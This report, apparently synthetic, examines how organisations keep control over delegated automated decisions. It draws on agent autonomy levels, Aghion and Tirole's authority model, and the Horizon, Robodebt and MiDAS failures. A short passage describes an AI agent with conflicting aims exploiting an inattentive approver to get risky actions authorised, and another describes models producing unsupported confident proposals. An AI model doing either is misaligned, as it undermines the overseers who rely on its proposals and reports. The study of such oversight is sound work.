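# Keeping people in control of organisations that delegate decisions to AI

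## What it means for people to stay in control of an organisation

For decades, companies and public bodies have used software to make or prepare decisions. Banks use it to score loan applications, welfare agencies use it to search for overpayments, and Canadian immigration officials have used it since 2014 for part of their work on applications. Newer systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also carry out decisions, such as by writing to a supplier, placing an order or making a payment. However well the systems perform, people control an organisation only if they can find out what its systems have decided, overrule them, repair them and, if necessary, do without them.

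Supplier contracts show the difficulty on a small scale. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because extra human buyers would have cost more than they brought in. Walmart gave these negotiations to a chatbot, which bargains with the suppliers' staff. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's centre for transport and logistics, says Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, by contrast, a human expert approves the final agreement.

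In an arrangement like Maersk's, the software might negotiate with a haulage firm for six rounds and settle on a price, a payment date and a penalty clause. A manager then reads a half-page summary and signs. She formally made the decision and could have refused, but she never saw the offers the software turned down, she would need a day to reconstruct them, and thirty more contracts are waiting. It is therefore unclear whether she or the software chose the penalty clause.

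### Agents and loops

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in AI. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by a language model's ability to direct its own process and tool use. Here, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, payments or code, with limited supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so even a very able agent may have to consult its user before every step.

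With a human in the loop, a person must approve a decision before it takes effect, as at Maersk. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list both as ways to secure oversight. Some sellers let the customer choose. Vertice (2026) announced an agent that negotiates software purchases, which can either run alone from start to finish or let staff review every round. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already close deals while companies are still working out how much authority software should have.

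The label given to a user's role can overstate how much control they have. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an "approver" hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An "observer" can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers, and they point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead poses similar risks to one that needs none.

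### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Subordinates gain real authority by having better information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because her own choice would probably be worse.

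Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, in the older sense of someone who works on her behalf. They have several possible projects, which all look alike at first. One would give the principal her highest profit, B, and one would give the agent his highest private benefit, b. For each of them, at least one project is so bad that choosing without knowing the payoffs is worse than doing nothing. Both can investigate the projects. The principal learns the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each has to put in more effort to raise that probability.

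The principal knows the payoffs with probability E, and then picks her favourite project whatever the agent has proposed. With probability (1−E)e only the agent knows them, so he proposes his favourite and she approves it. With probability (1−E)(1−e) neither knows, the agent says so, and no project goes ahead. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1−E)e, even though the principal has the right to overrule him every time.

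Suppose a purchasing agent learns the payoffs nine times in ten, so e = 0.9, and the manager has time to study 60 contracts a month. If she receives 100 contracts a month, E is 0.6. If the software brings in 600, she can study only a tenth of them, and E falls to 0.1.

| | Manager knows and chooses | Agent's choice prevails | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| E = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

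The agent's share of the decisions has risen from 36% to 81%, and the number of contracts it decides on has risen from 36 a month to 486, but the manager's powers have not changed.

Whether the principal should mind the fall in E depends on how closely the agent's aims match hers. Aghion and Tirole call this match α, and the agent's favourite project earns the principal αB on average. Her expected profit per contract, before the cost of checking, is EB + (1−E)eαB. The fall in E lowers this from 0.94B to 0.87B when α is 0.95, but from 0.78B to about 0.5B when α is 0.5. Even then, the firm's total profit may rise because it now has six times as many negotiated contracts, which is a large part of why firms accept the trade-off.

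The model also explains why checking can decline without anyone ordering it. A principal who approves proposals without knowing the payoffs can expect αeB, so knowing them adds only (1−αe)B. Let α be 0.8. If the agent knows the payoffs half the time, the principal gains 0.6B from knowing them herself; if he knows them nine times in ten, she gains 0.28B. Having a better agent cuts her gain by more than half, so a sensible manager will supervise less. Aghion and Tirole find that superiors also review urgent decisions less closely, and that a superior with many subordinates loses control over each of them.

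They also have a counterpart to the human on the loop, which they call contingent delegation. The agent starts work without prior approval, and the principal may evaluate it afterwards and stop it at a cost. She stops it only when the loss from letting it run exceeds that cost. The more it costs to stop a project, the more mistakes she will knowingly let stand.

### What the model leaves out when the agent is software

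Aghion and Tirole saw some benefit in the principal's loss of control. A subordinate who expects his boss to interfere puts in less work, so an overloaded boss, who interferes less, gets more initiative from him. They conclude that the best-designed organisations always run with some overload. This argument depends on the subordinate being able to withhold effort, and a purchasing program does not reduce its effort because a manager rejected its last three proposals. A manager who stops checking the program saves time but gets no extra diligence in return, so one of the main reasons for leaving a good subordinate alone does not apply.

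A language model also differs from the agent in the economic model in what it may do when it knows nothing. The agent admits that he has learned nothing, and the principal can approve his proposals without checking them because the agent makes them only when he knows the payoffs. A language model can produce a fluent proposal without any knowledge to support it; Feng and colleagues mention invented references as one thing a user may have to catch. In the table above, the cases where neither party knows the payoffs are harmless because no project goes ahead. If the software proposes a contract anyway in those cases and the manager signs, then at E = 0.1 nine contracts in a hundred go through although nobody knew whether they were any good.

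*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest in gathering authority for its own sake, and that the gap between formal and actual control moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more guarded. It says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still act in ways their users did not intend, and that this could change entirely once agents act for many different parties. The case of OpenAI's agents, discussed later, is a reason not to treat the absence of hidden agendas as settled.

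The organisation may not be the one that sets the agent's limits. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes "stacked delegation", in which a company hands judgement to an AI system whose range of possible recommendations an outside vendor has already fixed through training. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, tested this with 20 two-way business decisions, comparing versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, but Park had no untrained versions of them for comparison, so that evidence is indirect. The mathematics of Park's measure also implies that the push needed to overturn a recommendation more than triples when the system's initial leaning goes from 90%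 to 99%. A manager in this position can reject a recommendation but may be unable to get the system to make a different one. These results don't cover a company that runs and trains its own model.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) stresses that a software agent may keep learning after it is given authority, so a manager's estimate of e or α can become outdated. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that keeps adjusting the agent's authority as evidence about it comes in. Its reason is that theories such as Aghion and Tirole's largely predate modern AI and do not cover adaptive models as decision-makers. Checking the agent may also become harder each year if the manager's staff stop negotiating, because they may lose the skill to judge a negotiation (deskilling).

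The organisation's own rules can also shift real authority to software, even though software holds no office. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a system's outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even if the system doesn't understand its role as a human would. Requiring staff to explain in writing whenever they depart from the software's advice, but not when they follow it, would be enough to give the software this authority.

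### Five conditions for correcting a system

A right of refusal is therefore only part of what an organisation needs. Its ability to correct an automated system depends on five conditions.

1. People notice the error. Somebody sees that a result is wrong, and the news reaches a person who can act on it. The haulage firm may spot a bad clause years before the buyer does.
2. They understand it. A buyer who sees freight costs climb still has to learn whether the market moved or the agent misread a term, and for that she needs records and people able to read them.
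3. They have the authority to order a change. This is formal authority, and it has to extend to the system itself as well as to the single contract. A vendor may hold part of it.
4. They have the means to stop the system. Someone must be able to withdraw its access to email and payments in time, and to deal with what it has already set in motion. Switching off a purchasing agent does not cancel the contracts it has concluded.
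5. They can carry on without it. The organisation needs fallback capacity: the staff, skills, records and tools to do the work while the system is off.

This report assesses each case against the list, which is its own and not a legal test or an engineering standard. Noticing and understanding correspond roughly to E in Aghion and Tirole's model, and the means to stop a system corresponds roughly to the cost of intervening under contingent delegation. Carrying on has no counterpart in the model, because doing nothing there causes no loss. In practice it can, as when a hospital switches off the system that orders its supplies and has no other way to order them.

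How much of this an organisation needs depends on the decision. Walmart could go back to standard terms for its smallest suppliers tomorrow, which would be poor business but a good fallback. Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a start-up selling purchasing agents, makes a similar case for small orders. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a Chinese write-up of a podcast interview, quotes him as saying that companies never cared about purchases below $50,000, so even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk. But Keil also says in the interview that customers begin by approving every round and, as their trust grows, let the agent negotiate alone, first over thousands of dollars and eventually over hundreds of thousands. Lio keeps human specialists involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is describing his own product, but the progression is plausible, and it means that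 a firm has to reconsider at each step whether the safeguards that suited small orders are still enough.

### Catastrophic risk and the limits of the evidence

Some researchers consider loss of control a catastrophic risk because it could become widespread. When one company cannot correct its purchasing system, its customers can leave and a court can intervene. If most companies, courts and ministries depended on systems they could not correct, nobody outside would be left to intervene. Feng and colleagues list "societal disempowerment" among the gradual harms of autonomous AI, an idea developed at length in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. They also describe a quicker route to harm, in which an agent whose aims conflict with its user's exploits an approver's inattention to get risky actions authorised.

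The evidence on this question has two weaknesses. Much of it comes from software older than today's AI, such as accounting programs and rules for detecting fraud, so it is a better guide to how institutions behave than to how AI agents do. There is little research on who holds authority when organisations use the newer systems. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on people and technology at work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds the authority to decide. The second weakness is that serious failures are more likely to be documented. A system that ruins people may lead to a public inquiry, with witnesses and published documents, while one that a clerk quickly corrects leaves at most an email. The cases can therefore show how correction fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

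## The Post Office and the Horizon accounting system

One of the best-documented failures to correct an automated system involves accounting software with no AI in it. In 1999 the UK Post Office began to install Horizon, from a British subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of these branches, recorded their sales and payments on it. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. It took until 2019 for a court to establish that faults in Horizon could create such shortfalls.

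Horizon only kept accounts, and people had the formal authority to decide whom to pursue, unlike in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts automatically. But these people had little information apart from Horizon's balances and rarely looked for more, so in practice the balances determined whom they pursued.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. A shortfall could mean that someone had stolen money, miscounted it or keyed in a payment wrongly, or that Horizon had duplicated or lost a transaction. Subpostmasters had no good way to tell which, because their terminals gave them only limited reports and Fujitsu held the detailed records.

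The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office treated this as a duty to make good any shortfall they could not explain. The High Court did not reject that reading until March 2019, in the first main judgment on a claim by 555 subpostmasters. Each branch had to close its accounts before it could go on trading. A subpostmaster with a shortfall could pay it, accept it as a debt, or falsely declare that the cash was there. The false declaration was a crime that the Post Office could prove without showing that anyone had stolen anything.

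The Post Office's helpline typically told callers how to balance the books instead of looking for a software fault. The helpline had done the same with Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon. The CCRC, the body that refers possible miscarriages of justice to the appeal courts, describes the case of Narinder Aujla, who ran a branch in Dudley in the 1990s. He covered small losses with his own money until they grew too large. The helpline then advised him to roll them over to the next week, and the total increased each time he did. He went to prison for four months in 1998 over a £10,000 shortfall, which he later repaid in instalments.

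Reporting a problem repeatedly did not help much under Horizon either. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He represented himself, lost in 2007, and had to pay costs of more than £300,000, which bankrupted him. Post Office staff sometimes asked Fujitsu what had happened. The March 2019 judgment, which the public inquiry filed as *Post Office Group Litigation*, describes their attempts to get an explanation for the shortfalls of Mrs Stubbs, who had a good record going back more than two decades. The Post Office called none of these staff as witnesses, so the judge could not establish how much they had known.

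The Post Office employed its own investigators, and in England and Wales it brought its own criminal prosecutions. It was therefore the alleged victim of theft, and it also owned the accounts used as evidence, decided how far to examine them and chose the charge. Defendants charged with theft often pleaded guilty to false accounting to try to avoid prison, and after a guilty plea no court examined Horizon. Independent prosecutors did not provide much protection, however, since public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also brought cases based on Horizon's figures.

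### The presumption that the computer worked

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had reversed this rule by requiring the prosecution to show that the computer was operating correctly, according to Green's *Computer says guilty* (2023). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The repeal of section 69 took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

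Formally, a defendant needs to do little to challenge the presumption. The prosecution still has to prove guilt, and once the defendant produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the system worked. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and a defendant had to know which records existed before she could ask for them. Her own insistence that the figures were wrong carried little weight, because someone who had stolen the money would also say that.

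Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. In *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, Elkington treats the repeal of section 69 as one of the things that made them possible. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, the journalist Nick Wallis says that to his knowledge nobody quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence and argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

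Wallis's observation does not settle the question, because a rule can matter without anyone quoting it, for instance by leading a lawyer to advise a client to plead guilty. Aujla's case is harder to dismiss. A court convicted him in 1998, when section 69 was still in force, so restoring it would not have been a sure protection. The presumption probably made the Post Office's cases easier to win, but the Post Office's failure to disclose known faults seems to have done more damage.

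Reforms have not yet removed the presumption. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords in February 2026 to reinstate section 69. In March she returned with a milder amendment, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through legislation. He also cited a letter from the minister about stricter rules abroad, such as Germany's requirement that a system meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on its output. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, trusting in the promised rules and in guidance for prosecutors.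 The government's approach in 2026 therefore adds safeguards but keeps the presumption, and Hansard records one peer's complaint that this leaves an "absurdity" in place.

### Who knew about the faults

Fujitsu's support engineers knew the most about Horizon's faults, which they had dealt with since the system's early years and recorded in an internal log. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had publicly denied as late as 2015 that anyone could do this.

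Some of the engineers' knowledge reached Post Office staff. In the autumn of 2010, people from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a fault that had affected about 60 branches. They noted that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if they heard of the fault, and might use it to dispute other shortfalls, including in court. They considered having Fujitsu alter the branches' figures, and saw that this could raise questions about tampering. A colleague sent a description of the fault to a Post Office lawyer a few days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey whom the Post Office accused of stealing £74,000. She argued in her defence that Horizon might be at fault, but the Post Office did not disclose the document to her. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

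In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, advised that the Fujitsu engineer who had been the Post Office's expert witness had known of bugs and had not told the courts. He said the Post Office should not use this witness again. The Post Office had outside lawyers review past cases and largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not tell Misra, at whose trial the engineer had testified. Because Clarke's advice was confidential between lawyer and client, the people it could have helped did not see it until their appeals in 2020.

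Executives had also received warnings. The Post Office hired independent forensic accountants, Second Sight, in 2012 and ended their work in 2015 after they became critical. In January 2015, while preparing to appear before MPs, the chief executive asked colleagues whether remote access to branch accounts was possible and told them she needed to say it was not. The chair of the public inquiry, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, later concluded that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. Payne's (2025) *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* quotes his finding that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that he also found Fujitsu employees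 knew of the bugs.

Each conviction made it harder for the Post Office to admit a fault in Horizon. In 2000 an admission would have meant some embarrassment and a repair. By 2013 it would have threatened hundreds of convictions and led to large claims for compensation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Post Office had more to lose by intervening with every mistake it had already let stand. It was still resisting in 2019, when it asked the High Court judge to withdraw from the case midway through the trial about Horizon.

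### How the correction came

The pressure came from outside the Post Office. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, started his campaign about 2003, and the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance followed in 2009, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026). Until subpostmasters found one another, each could argue only from their own branch's accounts. Their group claim settled in 2019 for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees, but the case had put Horizon's records before a judge.

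Courts quashed the first convictions in 2020, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal cleared 39 more people. Appeals were slow, and by the start of 2024 courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. That January a television drama about Bates caused public outrage. In May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed all qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without a court examining each case. Scotland passed its own version. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear some guilty people. The Act does not cover prosecutions by the UK's benefits department, which pursued about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

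The inquiry put the number of people prosecuted at about 1,000, according to City AM. All but 50 to 60 of them were convicted, and 236 people went to prison. The press often gives a figure of about 700, which roughly matches the number of cases that the Post Office itself brought. Williams also found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what they had suffered. This is more cautious than headlines such as the NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

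Many more people lost money or their branches without being prosecuted. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims they had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with quashed convictions will stay open to new claims until July 2027.

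The inquiry has published only the first volume of its final report, on the victims' suffering and compensation, in July 2025. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), Williams explained that Volumes 2 to 6, a chronological account of the scandal, will be published together after the people he criticises have had a chance to respond. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which relays a BBC report from late 2026, gives early 2027 as their expected publication date. Police are focusing on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*), but prosecutors have not yet decided on any charges.

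### Horizon and the five conditions

Subpostmasters noticed the errors early, since those with good records and a sudden gap in their accounts had good reason to suspect the new system. They told the helpline and the investigators, who treated their reports as excuses or signs of guilt. Thousands of people were in a position to notice faults, but the organisation had no way for their reports to count as evidence about Horizon.

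The Post Office was less able than its supplier, Fujitsu, to judge the system on which its prosecutions depended. Fujitsu's engineers could trace a fault through the detailed records, but the Post Office had to request those records and subpostmasters could not see them. The Post Office called Fujitsu's engineer as its expert witness.

The Post Office had the authority it needed over debts and prosecutions, and no technical obstacle prevented it from withdrawing a case at any time. It had less control over the software, which Fujitsu ran under contract.

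The Post Office could not easily have carried on without Horizon, which had replaced the older accounts throughout the network. It still uses the system, and in 2026 it named the companies that will take over running it from Fujitsu. But it could have stopped the harm while keeping Horizon for everyday accounts, by requiring independent evidence before it demanded money or accused anyone. Fallback capacity in the form of separate branch records would also have given subpostmasters something to check Horizon against.

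### Dishonest people or misplaced reliance

On one reading, delegation to software had little to do with the scandal, and people who lied or protected themselves were to blame. There is strong evidence for this. Staff discussed a fault in Horizon and its effect on court cases in 2010, lawyers knew in 2013 that an expert witness had withheld information, and the Post Office later denied that branch accounts could be accessed remotely. Its present chair, Nigel Railton, said in a Post Office statement (2025) that "lots of people made choices over two decades" which caused serious harm. An earlier program, Capture, also supports this reading, because if the Post Office blamed branch staff for losses under that program too, the habit was older than Horizon.

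This better explains why the error lasted than how it began. A helpline worker in 2001, or a magistrate, might not have known of any bug or had anything to hide. They relied on an exact-looking figure that came from a system they could not inspect and that courts were legally expected to trust. Because of that reliance, defensive managers only had to keep quiet about the faults. Otherwise, they would have needed other proof of theft in each case, such as missing banknotes or unexplained spending.

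Honest managers could have ended the prosecutions by 2010, or 2013 at the latest, without changing the software or the contract. Most of the blame for the later years therefore belongs to people who had the information and the authority to act on it. How to divide the blame for the earlier years is less clear, and Volumes 2 to 6 of the inquiry's report may change the assessment, since they will set out when particular people learned of the faults.

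## Automated debt and fraud findings in Australia and Michigan

Post Office staff relied on Horizon's figures, but they still decided whom to accuse. Two welfare agencies took staff out of that decision. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government calculated debts for people who had received benefits and demanded the money, often without any official examining the case. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find a claimant guilty of fraud, impose a penalty and start collecting it without anyone being involved.

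Neither system was sophisticated. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion in a claim by five people whom the agency had accused. Both systems made the same mistake about when people had earned their money.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australia works out most benefits by the fortnight. Claimants report their earnings for each fortnight, and the benefit falls as their earnings rise. The tax office, however, usually held only an annual total from each employer. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided this total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one, a method called income averaging.

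Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in that fortnight.

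| While she is out of work | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The yearly total is correct, but averaging moves half of her wages into months when she earned nothing. If the employer had recorded the dates of her job, the department could have spread her pay over only those dates. That would not have helped a casual worker who remained employed all year but worked only some weeks.

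Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many benefit recipients do not work standard hours. Averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

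### How the recipient came to carry the burden of proof

For years, the department treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. Officers looked into about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. After the department moved the process online in 2016, it sent as many as 20,000 letters a week, which was possible only because officers no longer gathered the evidence.

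Each letter asked the recipient to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the recipient did not reply, or could not document their pay fortnight by fortnight, the system used the average and raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% recovery fee. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips from jobs they had left more than five years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to disprove it, without the department's power to make employers hand over records.

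### Five years of warnings

Before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in late 2014 that calculating debts from averaged income would be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 nevertheless indicated that no new law was needed. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. Morrison rejected the finding.

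By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful, and ministers later cited the report in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office as well as the departments, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

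From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes these rulings as numerous. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and each settled only one person's debt. The department could have obtained a public ruling on the method by appealing to the tribunal's second level, but it chose not to and went on averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 an outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the department did not have the opinion finalised.

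Officials could respond to all these warnings without changing the method, by improving the letters, accepting the loss of a single debt or leaving a legal opinion unfinished. It was harder to handle a court case this way. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, sued in the Federal Court in 2019 after the government took her tax refund towards a debt of about A$2,750. The department recalculated the debt as less than A$2, but the case continued because she was also claiming interest on the refund. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis, and about a week later it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

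### The Royal Commission and the cost

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Her report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* the day the report was published. Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method could become government policy, but she wrote in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that she was more startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

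Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court gave similar totals when he approved a class-action settlement in 2021, and said the government had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded that sum, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation without admitting liability. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers challenged the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

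### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. Employers reported wages by the quarter. According to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system spread each total over every week of the quarter, even if a claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. Robodebt made the same error by spreading income over a longer period, but MiDAS treated the resulting gap as possible fraud and not only as a debt.

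According to the 2020 opinion, the system then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 by post, the system found that she had deliberately misled the agency. It made the same finding for certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The system usually made its findings at night. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it could intercept her tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

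Many claimants learned of a finding only after the deadline for appeal. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, had agreed to electronic notices and stopped reading them once she no longer claimed benefits. A staff member opened her fraud case in 2014. A year later the agency treated her silence as proof of fraud and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, so the agency was not solely at fault.

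Replying in time did not necessarily stop the agency from collecting. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested within the deadline. The agency took his tax refund the following June. It only later reviewed what he had sent and accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits all along.

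Bridge Michigan reports that the agency laid off 400 workers, a third of its staff, a year before MiDAS started. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *Employers* puts the number at 450 and attributes the layoffs to budget cuts, while according to testimony filed with the Maryland General Assembly, cutting more than 400 jobs was one of the new system's aims. Both explanations could be true, since an agency can more easily accept a budget cut if it expects software to do the work.

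The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Even this design favoured the software, because an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. But this hesitation was also a check on weak accusations, and the automatic process had nothing to replace it.

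### Error rates with and without staff

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Its best-known result is from the first batch, where it overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings made by computer alone, or 93%, according to Associated Press (2017). Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past automation failures* (2026) attributes the 93% to the state's auditor general, but the Associated Press attributes it to a state review requested by Congressman Sander Levin.

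News reports often compare this 93% with a 44% error rate for cases that involved staff. The 44% comes from the finished review, in which the error rate for computer-only findings was also below 93% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). An interim count appears in the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

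| Cases reviewed | Number | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, finished review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff involved, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Staff involved, finished review | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. It is informative because the same software flagged both groups in the same period and the same agency later reviewed them. Findings that staff had handled were about half as likely to be reversed.

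However, nobody assigned cases to staff or to the computer at random, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) notes that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Some of the difference may therefore reflect which claimants could be reached. But contacting claimants is much of a caseworker's job, so removing that effect entirely would understate the value of having a caseworker.

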